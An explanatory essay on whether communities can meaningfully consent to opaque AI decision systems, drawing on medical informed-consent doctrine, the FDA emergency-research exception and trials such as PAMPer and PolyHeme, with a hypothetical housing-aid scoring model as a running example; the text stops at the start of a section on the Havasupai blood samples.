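# Can communities meaningfully consent to opaque AI systems?

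## What informed consent requires, and how opacity gets in its way

Informed consent is voluntary authorisation by a competent person who understands what they are authorising and could have refused. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors must obtain informed consent before most surgery and researchers before most experiments on people. A similar demand now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), because public agencies and companies use AI systems to make or guide decisions about people who never chose those systems. They help decide which benefit claims are inspected, whose face a police camera matches to a watchlist, and which report of child neglect a social worker follows up first.

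Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people they affect, and sometimes the engineers who built them, cannot adequately explain or predict what the systems will do. A deployer (the agency or company that puts a system into use, as distinct from the developer that built it) may respond by publishing the limits it knows about. This disclosure might help make the deployment legitimate, in the sense that the deployer has the right to impose the system on people. Or it might only shift responsibility, so that the people who were warned bear the blame and the losses when something goes wrong.

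Suppose a city housing office cannot fund every applicant for emergency rent aid. It buys a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past cases to predict which households will lose their homes without help, and pays the highest-scoring applicants first. The office tells every applicant by letter that the model scored one eligible household in twelve too low during testing, and that it may fail in other ways nobody has found yet. A tenant reads the letter, understands every word and applies, because the rent is due on Friday and no other fund exists. The tenant has certainly had a warning, but it is much less clear whether they have consented to anything.

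### What consent does

Consent allows competent adults to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophical account of what a consenting person has to understand. For example, a surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen without permission commits battery, but the same incision with permission is ordinary treatment. Nir Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, treats consent in medicine as a legitimacy requirement. A substantial intervention on a competent adult is normally impermissible without consent, even if doctors recommend the intervention, other people would benefit and the patient agreed to it last week.

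People consent to an act under some description of it. A man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer has not agreed to anything else the doctor might do. So when an AI system is hard to describe, it is also hard to say what a person has permitted.

Eyal reviews seven reasons that philosophers have given for requiring consent and finds difficulties with all of them, but two help with the tenant's case. One is protection, since patients usually judge their own good better than a stranger does. The other is non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under someone else's arbitrary control. The housing office's letter does little for either purpose, because the tenant cannot use it to avoid a bad score and the office has as much power over the application as before.

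On the components of informed consent there is wide agreement. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list the five that recur across law, medicine and philosophy:

- competence, the ability to make the decision at hand
- disclosure of what the other party proposes to do, with its risks
- comprehension of what that party has disclosed
- voluntariness, or freedom from control by others
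- consent itself, the act of saying yes

Faden and Beauchamp think this list leans too heavily on disclosure because it developed around malpractice suits. A physician who undergoes a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent without being told anything. They also think "consent" is too weak a word for the last item. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it but does not authorise it, and many patients go along with their doctors in the same way. To authorise something, a person must use their own authority to give someone else permission.

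They then distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. The second is consent that counts as effective because it satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old decides, after long thought, to give a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her authorisation is autonomous but legally void. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient who signed it had not.

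Institutions need such rules because a hospital cannot directly observe what its patients are thinking. Faden and Beauchamp propose judging the rules by their results. Other things being equal, a set of rules is better if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones and certifies fewer that are not genuine. If a city ordinance required the housing office to send its letter, the office could comply fully without obtaining a single authorisation, because the letter contains no request to the tenant.

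Their account also affects who is to blame for mistakes. A person who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives the other party authority to carry it out, on the assumption that the other party won't be negligent. Shifting responsibility is therefore a legitimate part of real consent, but it depends on that authorisation. A deployer that cites its warning as a reason for the tenant to bear the consequences of a mistake is claiming that responsibility has shifted even though the tenant never authorised the act. New York City's chatbot for business owners raised this issue in practice.

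Voluntariness is harder to judge. The tenant has no decent alternative to applying, but that alone cannot void consent. As Eyal points out, a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with nasty side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks it wrong to give her the drug. One proposed test is whether the offer itself unfairly removes options. The doctor gave the patient an option after illness had taken away her others, whereas the housing office may have taken one away from the tenant. If a caseworker used to read each file, and the office ended that practice when it bought the model, then the office itself created the lack of choice it now cites. If it had kept the caseworker for anyone who asked, the tenant's decision to accept a score would look much more like consent.

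### What the law requires people to be told

American judges wrote *The Nuremberg Code* into their 1947 judgment on German doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. It states first that the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential". Before agreeing, the subject must learn the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method, all hazards "reasonably to be expected", and any possible effects on health. Everyone who starts, directs or engages in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent and may not delegate it. Because the hazards to be disclosed are only those reasonably expected, a subject can consent under the Code even if the experiment has hazards that nobody expects.

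The best-known American test for informed consent in ordinary medicine comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with severe back pain. A surgeon, William Spence, recommended a spinal operation but did not mention that roughly one in a hundred such operations ends in paralysis. Spence thought the figure might scare patients away from surgery they needed. A day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down.

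The judges held that a doctor must reveal a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead. Such a risk is "material", and even a very small chance of death or serious disability may well qualify. The judges refused to let the customs of the medical profession determine how much a patient is told. They also declined to require "full" disclosure, which they thought unrealistic for doctors and mostly useless to patients. They judged the doctor's duty by what the doctor knew or should have known at the time about the patient's need for information.

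*The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission, sets out principles for research with human subjects. Respect for persons requires, in most cases, that subjects take part voluntarily and with adequate information. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. For information, it suggests a "reasonable volunteer" standard: people should be told enough to decide whether to take part, knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for their own care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it. Of the classic tests, this one comes closest to addressing uncertainty directly.

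The UK Supreme Court adopted a more personal version of the materiality test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk, believing that women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did stick, and lack of oxygen caused a grave injury. The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. A doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with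 technical information", let alone by routinely collecting signatures. In return, the court expected patients to accept responsibility for risks they had knowingly chosen.

Much of this applies to the housing office. An error rate of one score in twelve is plainly material to somebody who may lose a home, and the court's remark about bombarding patients with technical information would cover a link to the model's technical documentation. But the tests in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* divide known risks into those a doctor must mention and those a doctor may leave out. They give no guidance on a risk that no one has discovered, except that a doctor is not at fault for leaving it out.

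Informing people is also different from asking for their consent. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist and legal scholar whose complaint Faden and Beauchamp discuss, thought that American courts had imposed only a duty to warn and called it informed consent. He believed the doctrine should give patients a decisive role in the decision, which longer disclosures could not achieve. His complaint fits AI deployments even better than medicine, because a patient who is warned can still refuse treatment, while a community warned about an AI system may have no way to refuse it.

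In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill (2007) also argue against the idea that consent depends on ever more information. On their view, consent is a way to waive particular norms for a particular purpose. There are norms against cutting people, touching them and passing on their secrets. A patient who agrees to an appendectomy waives the norm against cutting for this surgeon and this operation, and every other norm stays in force. The patient needs to know which protection they are giving up and for what purpose. Complete information is an incoherent ideal in any case, since every description of an act leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also draws from their book an argument that consent should not require any given risk to be disclosed or understood. If the aim is to restore trust and deter abuse, it is enough that people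 can easily get the information when they suspect something.

Under the waiver account, the tenant does not have to understand how the model computes a score. But the office must be able to name the protection the tenant is setting aside, such as the expectation that a person will read the file before the city turns it down. A letter that describes the model but doesn't mention that a caseworker will no longer read the file omits the fact the waiver depends on. Waiving that protection also would not excuse the office from testing the model properly.

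### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Each one undermines a different part of consent.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company hides its model from competitors, or an agency hides its model from people who might game it. This blocks the disclosure that informed consent requires, but the deployer can choose to disclose, or a law can compel it to. Where publication would do real harm, an outside auditor can examine the model on the public's behalf.

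Lack of expertise limits comprehension, because code and statistics mean little to most people even when a deployer publishes all of them. Medicine has long dealt with this problem. Few patients could follow a surgical textbook, but a good surgeon can explain what matters to a patient in a few minutes. The remedy is explanation, which takes effort and sometimes fails.

Secrecy and lack of expertise keep a tenant from learning what somebody else knows, but with complexity at scale there may be nobody who knows. A modern model combines a very large number of inputs and learned numerical settings, and those settings are found by mathematical optimisation, with no regard to whether a person could follow the reasoning. Even an expert with full access may be unable to explain satisfactorily why one household scored 41 and its neighbour 67. Giada Pistilli, writing for the AI company Hugging Face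 in *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), asks how anyone can meaningfully consent when even a system's creators do not fully know what it will do with people's data.

Complexity does not necessarily rule out consent. Scientists still argue over how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness, yet patients validly consent to them every day. A patient needs a fair idea of what will happen, including how often people wake during surgery and how often someone dies. Not knowing the mechanism is acceptable when the outcomes are well known. The opacity of an AI system is therefore a problem for consent mainly to the extent that it makes the consequences of using the system unpredictable.

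*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes two problems with consenting to the use of personal data in AI systems. The "scope problem" is that people cannot foresee how their data will be used. An actor who lends a voice for audiobooks, for example, cannot know everything a synthetic copy might later say. The "temporality problem" is that withdrawing permission does little once data has shaped a model, because removing its influence is technically hard and expensive. Consent to the use of data is narrower than consent to a deployment, but both problems have a counterpart in the housing office. Staff could start using the scores to decide who gets a home visit. The developer could also retrain the model in the spring, and the letter would then no longer describe the system in use.

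Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, finds the same problem in medical research. Some studies use machine learning to predict mental illness from smartphone data such as location, call logs and screen time. The researchers can describe the data they collect, but how the algorithm turns these data into a prediction is largely a "black box", so no one can fully explain what participants are agreeing to.

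### Consenting to what nobody knows

The housing office's letter contains two quite different admissions. The figure of one household in twelve is a measured limit. Somebody ran the model on cases with known answers and counted the mistakes, and could go on to count them separately for pensioners or for families with children. An applicant can weigh such a number, so the materiality test applies to it in the ordinary way. (The number holds only for applicants like those in the test, which an honest letter would add.)

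The admission that the model "may fail in other ways" is different because it covers failures nobody has found yet. The model might, for example, mark down people who earn their wages in cash without anyone having noticed. The office cannot disclose a failure it doesn't know about. It can only give a general caution, which is true of every system and so gives people no basis for comparison. But it could also report how long the model had been in use, on how many cases, and which groups it had never been tested on. People could then judge how much remains untested, even though nobody can say what failures further testing would find.

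One appealing argument is that nobody can validly consent to a system with failures that nobody can name. The reasoning is that valid consent requires people to understand what they authorise, and nobody understands such a failure.

The argument is too strong, because it would also forbid every first-in-human drug trial. In these trials, healthy volunteers take a compound that no human has taken before so that researchers can learn what it does. In March 2006, six men in London received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, and all six suffered organ failure. Tests on monkeys had not predicted this. Much of the criticism afterwards concerned the researchers' decision to dose the men within minutes of one another instead of waiting to see how the first one reacted. Regulators tightened the rules on dosing but continued to allow such trials.

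Bioethicists have explained why consent can be valid even when a research volunteer doesn't know all the risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that ignorance of side effects does not undermine consent when it results purely from the early stage of the science. The researcher doesn't know about these side effects either, and so has not deceived the volunteer. Bromwich and Millum (2013) go further and argue that consent can be valid even if the volunteer fails to understand some things that the researcher was right to disclose. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer reject autonomous authorisation as the test of validity in clinical research and look instead at whether the researcher has treated the volunteer fairly. Others hold that consent is valid despite poor understanding if people know how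 poor their understanding is and choose with that in mind. A volunteer can understand and authorise taking an unknown risk under stated conditions.

So the premise that people must understand what they authorise survives, and the inference from it fails. The reply, however, leans on the words "under stated conditions", and drug trials come with a good many conditions:

- **Independent review.** People with no stake in the result examine the plan before anyone takes a dose. Under *The Nuremberg Code* the experiment must also rest on animal work, and its risk may never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.
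- **Monitoring.** Staff watch each volunteer closely, with treatment at hand. The Code requires preparations against "even remote possibilities" of injury, disability or death.
- **Stopping rules.** The scientist in charge must end the experiment on probable cause to believe that carrying on would injure someone.
- **A right to leave.** Current research ethics allows a participant to withdraw at any point, for any reason. Someone who never joins loses nothing except the fee.

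These conditions help protect the volunteer from unknown risks, as disclosure does from known ones. No one can warn the volunteer about a particular reaction, but other people will be looking for it and have committed to act when it appears. The tenant has no such assurance. The office may never have shown the model to an outside reviewer. If the model marks down people who earn cash wages, their applications fail one at a time, in different households, and no one is in a position to see the pattern. No rule requires the office to switch the model off.

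A conscientious deployer could supply most of this. It could commission an outside review, audit a sample of rejected applications each month and commit in advance to suspending the model if errors reach a set rate. The right to leave is much harder to arrange for a public service, because leaving means going without the service. Kane sees the same false choice in consumer technology, where people can avoid data collection by giving up smartphones, but lose much of the contact with their community. Unknown risk is therefore a weaker objection to consent than it first appears. A stronger objection is that people cannot refuse without giving up a lot, which would be true even if the model were perfectly transparent.

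### Why a community is harder to ask than a patient

Deployers often call an arrangement consent when it is something else. The arrangements in the table differ in who decides and what happens when somebody says no.

| Arrangement | What people receive | Who decides | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that a system is in use | The deployer | None |
| Disclosure | An account of what the system does and its known limits and risks | The deployer | None |
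| Consultation | A chance to give their views | The deployer | It may persuade |
| Informed consent | An explanation and a request for permission | Each person | The system leaves that person alone |
| Community consent | A request to a body entitled to speak for the group | That body | The deployment does not go ahead for that group |
| Democratic authorisation | A vote, or a decision by elected representatives | The majority | It counts as one vote, and the outcome binds the losers |

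An opt-out includes people unless they act to exclude themselves, and it falls between disclosure and informed consent. Defenders say it respects people's control over their own lives as long as opting out stays easy. Critics, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, call this "presumed consent" a fiction, because a person who has never heard of a scheme has not agreed to it by staying silent. Opacity weakens the defence further, because people are unlikely to act against a risk they have had no chance to notice.

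A doctor seeks consent from one patient, who will bear most of the consequences. The affected community of an AI system is everyone whose treatment or risk the system changes, whether or not they use it or belong to an organised group. Many deployments affect either all of these people or none of them. A street camera cannot exclude one passer-by who objects, so requiring every individual's consent would give each resident a veto over everyone else. The community's membership also keeps changing, and next year's applicants for rent aid do not yet know that they will apply.

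It is also unclear who could consent on the applicants' behalf. A tribe or a trade union may have a body with the authority to consent or refuse, although the dispute over the Havasupai Tribe's blood samples showed how much can go wrong even then. The applicants for emergency rent aid in one city have no council or spokesperson, and most have never met. A city-wide vote would settle who decides, but most of the voters would be people who will never need the fund. If the model's undiscovered failure affects workers paid in cash, the majority can approve the model at no risk to itself.

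Some deployments may still be legitimate without individual consent. Governments justify many risky policies on other grounds. Eyal gives the example of a change in traffic rules, which can greatly alter the number of deaths, though nobody expects the city to ask each driver for consent. Eyal also considers studies of anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach, a risk few patients could assess. Asking each patient for consent might protect nobody, so Eyal suggests legal and technical safeguards instead, with a democratic decision about any remaining risk. Pistilli likewise argues that some decisions about AI may be too important to leave to individual consent alone, and proposes that communities govern how others use their collective data.

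Faden and Beauchamp would have resisted applying the term "informed consent" to communities. They knew that political philosophers since the seventeenth century had based governments' authority on the consent of the governed, but they still confined the term to medicine and research, where it had its history. Their caution makes sense, because a vote binds the people who lost it, while informed consent can never bind a patient who refuses. A council may have good authority to approve the housing office's model, provided its members can give the public reasons for relying on a system they cannot fully explain, but a tenant who voted against the model has still not consented to it.

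## Emergency medical trials: public notice in place of individual consent

In the United States, researchers testing emergency treatments can tell a whole community about a trial and then enrol individual members without asking them. For example, an ambulance crew might reach a woman who is unconscious and bleeding heavily. The experimental treatment can only help within the next half hour, and nobody knows who her relatives are. If doctors always had to wait for consent, they could never test such a treatment on the patients who need it.

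For a time, researchers got round this with "deferred consent", enrolling patients first and later asking them or their families for permission to continue. US regulators stopped accepting this in 1993 because it was not legally equivalent to informed consent, according to *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008), a review of public opinion on such trials. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, adopted a narrow exception, 21 CFR 50.24. *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) gives the agency's reasons and reports that it received about ninety comments on its draft, most of them favourable. Sixteen opposed it, generally from individuals who thought informed consent should never be waived.

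### What the rule requires

The decision belongs to an institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve research on people. Under the rule, which appears in full in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), the board may approve a trial without consent only if it finds and documents that:

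1. Patients face a life-threatening condition, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need the trial to learn whether the new treatment is safe and effective.
2. Consent is not feasible, because patients are too ill to give it, the treatment cannot wait for a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand.
3. Taking part offers patients the prospect of direct benefit. Animal and other earlier studies must support this, and the risks must be reasonable in light of the condition and the standard treatment.
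4. Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the waiver.
5. Researchers will try to reach a legal representative while the treatment can still work or, failing that, a relative, who may object.
6. Somebody will consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come.
7. Those communities will hear about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial starts, and about its results afterwards.
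8. An independent committee will monitor the data.

A physician not involved in the trial must agree with the board's findings, and the FDA must also authorise the trial. As soon as feasible, staff must tell the patient or family about the enrolment and the right to leave without penalty.

One commenter objected to the fourth condition, arguing that if a trial is good for patients, it is unethical to exclude unconscious people merely because researchers can find enough conscious volunteers. The FDA replied that nobody has a right to an experimental treatment. It ranked consent from the patient above consent from a representative, and both above no consent, and it wanted the exception to be "rare and narrow". Under the rule, a trial must therefore offer the prospect of benefit, but that prospect never excuses researchers from asking people who could answer.

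The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans, also commented that consent may be missing because a family has no telephone, or because it distrusts researchers and is likely to refuse. Waiving consent seems fair in the first case but overrides the family in the second, and communities with many distrustful families would have more members enrolled against their will. The FDA agreed, and wrote that it would not consider a rule allowing a waiver where people would have refused if asked. It relied partly on consultation to prevent this, so consultation is meant to find out whether patients who cannot speak would have said no.

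### Influence without a veto

Communities have no veto under the rule. The agency's guidance, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), states that consultation is not "community consent" and that a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. A board may approve a trial even if part of the community objects, though it should record its reasons. If objections are strenuous, the board may decide against holding the trial there.

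The guidance leaves much to the board's discretion. Opt-outs are optional, and so is measuring whether the consultation and publicity worked. But the FDA does set a minimum for publicity. A legal notice, a letter to specialist doctors and a briefing for hospital staff would not be enough, even together. If nobody attends a meeting, the board should not take that as a sign that nobody objects.

Some institutions nonetheless describe consultation as a kind of permission. Michigan State University's *Special Considerations* (2006), a policy in its research manual, says of the exception that "in essence the community 'consents'". The university forbids emergency research unless the patient or a representative consents, and the Department of Veterans Affairs also rejects waivers of consent, according to UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*. At UT Health San Antonio, approval in principle means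 that a study will probably go ahead if consultation shows "a positive consensus in the community". WCG, a commercial research reviewer, says the exception applies when the community is aware of the research and agrees to it.

This wording matters because it affects who seems responsible if a patient is harmed. Neal Dickert and Jeremy Sugarman, in an influential account, propose four ethical goals for consultation: better protection, greater benefit, legitimacy and shared responsibility. Shared responsibility is hard to defend when the board can overrule the community. People who are consulted but have no power to refuse do not take on responsibility for the outcome, for the same reason that the tenant who received the housing office's letter did not.

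Focus groups changed a trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, though they did not get all they asked for. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 27 participants, in four groups, supported the trial but asked, without prompting, that patients who later objected be able to have their data removed. The participants saw this as equivalent to giving consent. It conflicted with FDA requirements, because patients with bad outcomes might withdraw more often and so bias the results. Patients who objected could keep later procedures out of the data, but everything already collected stayed in. By contrast, nobody attended the first public notification meeting.

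### The PAMPer survey

Researchers can ask patients afterwards whether any of this publicity reached them. The Prehospital Air Medical Plasma trial (PAMPer) ran from May 2014 to October 2017. Air ambulance crews gave some badly injured patients thawed plasma, the liquid part of blood, on the way to hospital, and gave others standard care. Mortality was 9.8 percentage points lower with plasma. Before the trial, in 2012 and 2013, the researchers publicised it through radio, newspapers, websites, YouTube videos and flyers, and by telephoning random numbers in the eligible areas. Anyone who wanted to opt out could request a bracelet by phone or email.

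The trial enrolled 501 patients, 169 of them at its Pittsburgh site. In 2019, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues tried to reach all 169 and the relatives who had signed for their continued participation. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey on exception from informed consent* (2020) reports that 647 telephone calls led to 93 interviews, 36 with patients and 57 with relatives ("surrogates"), covering 70 of the 169 enrolments.

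None of the 93 had learned of the trial through the public disclosure or known that they could opt out. Eight (8.6 per cent) said they would have opted out, but 90.3 per cent were glad of the enrolment. Large majorities also approved of enrolment without consent, both in their own case and for the trial in general.

Some respondents may have heard a radio advertisement and forgotten it. The median interview took place three and a half years after enrolment, and 48.4 per cent of respondents did not recall that they or their relative had been in the trial. But in an earlier survey of about 530 emergency patients and visitors, which Lecouturier and colleagues review, only 5 per cent knew of any current research in their community under the exception.

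If 8.6 per cent of all 501 patients would have opted out, about 43 people entered an experiment they would have avoided. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and includes relatives' answers, but it shows why high average approval is not enough. Under a consent requirement, each of them could have refused, however many others were happy to take part.

The interviewer then told respondents that plasma had saved lives, before asking them to imagine that the trial had found either no benefit or harm. Their approval changed depending on which result they were considering.

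| Respondents who | Before hearing the result | After hearing of the benefit | After imagining no benefit, or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were glad of the enrolment | 90.3% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| Approved of enrolment without consent in their own case | 88.2% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| Approved of it for the trial in general | 81.7% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the fall from 90.3 to 79.6 per cent in the first row.

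### What later approval can justify

Doctors treat unconscious patients partly on the assumption that the patients would agree if they could, and approval of this kind is evidence that the assumption also holds for research. A board considering another plasma trial in Pittsburgh could reasonably expect most patients not to feel wronged by it. Patients who recover can also authorise later steps, such as follow-up visits.

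But nobody can authorise an act that is already over, and a patient who approves a week later never had the chance to stop it. The changes in approval shown in the table raise a further difficulty. When the PAMPer crews enrolled patients, nobody knew whether plasma would help, so the result has no bearing on whether the crews were right to enrol them. If approval rises and falls with the result, it partly measures how well the trial turned out.

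One commenter on the 1996 rule argued more harshly that families' high rate of agreement after the fact merely showed how little they knew about possible bad outcomes, such as survival in a vegetative state. This is unfair to families as a generalisation, but harder to dismiss for a survey in which nearly half the respondents did not remember the trial.

Many people never took part in the survey. By 2019, 41 of the 169 Pittsburgh patients had died, and only nine of their relatives gave interviews. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of other relatives, but nine is too few to reveal much. Another 32 people refused to participate, seven found the death too painful to discuss, and two were unhappy with the hospital or their insurance. The researchers had no accurate contact details for 30 patients and 38 surrogates. Of the 93 respondents, 82 were white and one was Black. People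 with a grievance were probably less likely to answer, so true approval may well be lower than 90 per cent. A city would have a similar gap if it surveyed only the tenants who had received rent aid.

People also tend to accept research without consent more readily for themselves than for others. In most of the earlier surveys Lecouturier and colleagues found, around half of the public did not agree with such research in general, though more would take part in it personally. The PAMPer respondents likewise approved of their own enrolment more often than of the general practice, which Campwala and colleagues attributed to reluctance to speak for other people. If they are right, a show of hands at a public meeting is a poor guide to whether those present think they may give permission for strangers.

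### Nine town halls for a low-risk trial

A more recent trial consulted people on a larger scale. Doctors usually sedate critically ill patients before inserting a breathing tube, and in many American hospitals the two most common sedatives are ketamine and etomidate. The Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation compared these drugs in 2,365 patients at six hospitals between 2022 and 2025. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparations.

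The researchers held nine town halls, with 156 attendees, and nine smaller sessions for 82 people, many of whom had experience of intubation or critical illness. They also surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. About 96 per cent of those surveyed agreed that the trial was important, and 92 per cent either agreed with running it without consent or were indifferent, though the combined figure does not show how many agreed. The cost was about $18,800 per site, not counting work at the coordinating centre.

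To publicise the trial more widely, the hospitals spent $8,291 on social media advertisements, which drew 1.2 million views. At the five of the six hospitals that reported the figure, about 10,500 people clicked through, or 1.4 per cent of those hospitals' views. That is far more people than any town hall could hold. But a view may only mean that an advertisement appeared on someone's screen, and nobody has yet asked the enrolled patients whether they had heard of the trial, as the PAMPer researchers asked theirs.

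The discussions did affect how the trial treated people. Participants wanted prompt notification after enrolment, and at a session for Black and African American residents they urged researchers to work actively to earn trust, given the history of research abuses. Lewis and colleagues revised the patient documents and staff training in response, though they did not count the changes. More significantly, six patient investigators had full votes on the trial's steering committee, which the federal rule does not require. The 156 people at the town halls had no share in decisions.

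The trial changed little for patients, which helps explain its warm reception. Doctors had used both sedatives on millions of people for decades, and a patient outside the trial would very likely have received one or the other anyway. The town halls' approval is weaker evidence of how communities would receive an experiment that replaces a treatment known to work.

### PolyHeme

One such experiment tested PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories, a company in Illinois, made from expired human blood. PolyHeme needed no blood-type matching and kept longer than ordinary blood. In the mid-2000s the company tested it on severely injured patients at some 30 trauma centres in 18 states, as Agres reported in *Controversial blood trial continues*.

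Ambulances generally carry salt solution, which replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen, so giving patients the blood substitute PolyHeme on the way to hospital caused little dispute. The main objection was to their treatment after arrival, when the comparison group received donated blood as needed but patients in the PolyHeme group could stay on the substitute for up to twelve hours, even though the hospital had blood available.

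Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, asks whether the trial met the condition that available treatments be "unproven or unsatisfactory". Northfield argued that blood is inadequate for some patients, and a defender of the trial pointed to a correlation between transfusion and organ failure. The FDA had also interpreted the condition generously, allowing a treatment to count as unsatisfactory if experts were genuinely uncertain whether the new one was as good or better. A "reasonable minority" of professionals was enough to establish this uncertainty. Stonecipher concludes that the trial may have complied with the FDA's guidance but not with any reasonable reading of the rule. The condition would exclude almost no trials if every treatment that could be improved counted as unsatisfactory.

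The timing of the treatment makes that criticism more persuasive. The trial was meant to imitate places where blood is unavailable, such as battlefields and remote areas, but the median patient reached hospital in 26 minutes, according to a 2026 review, *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*. Patients on PolyHeme then waited an average of 14.1 hours for a blood transfusion, against 1.5 hours in the comparison group. For most of that time, they were treated as if blood were unavailable, although they had access to it. It is difficult to see how this part of the trial directly benefited them.

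Residents could opt out, in theory. The American Prospect reported that anyone injured badly enough near a participating hospital entered the trial automatically unless they were conscious and declined, or were wearing a blue plastic bracelet that recorded their refusal. To get a bracelet from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, residents had to write to a doctor there. According to Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital*, the investigators said that most citizens who attended their public meetings approved of the study.

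It is less clear what people at such meetings were approving. The bioethicist Nancy King, who with two colleagues had published an open letter to ethics boards about the trial, told CBS News that community briefings had not made clear that patients would go without blood for hours in hospital. Many briefings also left out an earlier PolyHeme study. Northfield had meanwhile sued to stop a San Diego weekly from publishing information about the trial, arguing that it would reveal trade secrets. Approval at a public meeting, like consent, covers only what was described, so residents who pictured patients in an ambulance without blood had not approved withholding it in a hospital where it was available.

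The binding refusals came from the review boards. Leonard Glantz, an associate dean at Boston University, told The American Prospect that his institution had turned the study down because "it breached basic ethical requirements". Under the rule, when a board rejects a trial, the sponsor must promptly send the board's written findings to the FDA and to other boards considering the same trial.

The trial enrolled 714 patients. Duke Health, using the company's figures, reported that about 13 per cent of those who received PolyHeme died, against 10 per cent in the comparison group. The trial missed its goal of showing that PolyHeme was not materially worse than standard care. Another review, *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*, recounts that the FDA refused approval in May 2009 and that Northfield filed for bankruptcy. Neither this outcome nor PAMPer's success proves whether the enrolments were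 right, because the soundness of objections such as those to PolyHeme does not depend on a trial's results.

### A city's AI system under the same rule

The housing office with its scoring model can serve as a test case. Some cities did much more than this office, but its position is plausible for a city that has bought a model and told people about it.

| Safeguard in emergency trials | Position of the housing office |
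|---|---|
| Existing treatment unproven or unsatisfactory | Unknown, unless the office has measured how often caseworkers made mistakes |
| Consent not feasible | Not met, since applicants are conscious and the office has their addresses |
| Prospect of direct benefit | Mixed, because money for one household leaves less for another |
| Earlier testing | Met in part, by a test on past cases |
| Independent board that can refuse | None |
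| Consultation | None |
| Disclosure beforehand | A letter with one error rate |
| Disclosure of results | None planned |
| Independent monitoring | None |
| Right to leave without penalty | None, since leaving means losing the chance of aid |

The office does best on testing and disclosure, which are also the cheapest safeguards for a city to supply, since a vendor can provide an error rate and a letter costs little. Most of the safeguards it lacks would give some power to others, such as a board that can say no or a committee that watches for harm.

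The emergency exception also depends on patients being unable to consent. Applicants for rent aid can consent, so by the FDA's reasoning the office should ask them, however helpful the model may be. The case for skipping consent is somewhat stronger for a police camera on a busy street, because nobody can tell in advance who will walk past, but its operators could still hold meetings, submit to review by an outside board and publish results.

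Emergency trials have another protection, the comparison group. PolyHeme stayed off the market because researchers counted the deaths among patients who received it and among similar patients who did not. If the housing office has the model score every applicant from the first day, and keeps no group whose files a caseworker still reads, it will have no comparable way to discover that the model is doing worse than the caseworkers did.

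## The Havasupai blood samples: who can consent for a community, and to what

A review board can overrule a community that objects to an emergency trial, but some communities have their own governments that can refuse. In 1990 the tribal council of the Havasupai, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona, gave researchers from Arizona State University permission to study diabetes, and members of the Tribe then gave blood. Over the next thirteen years scientists also used that blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, without telling the council or the donors.

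### What the donors agreed to

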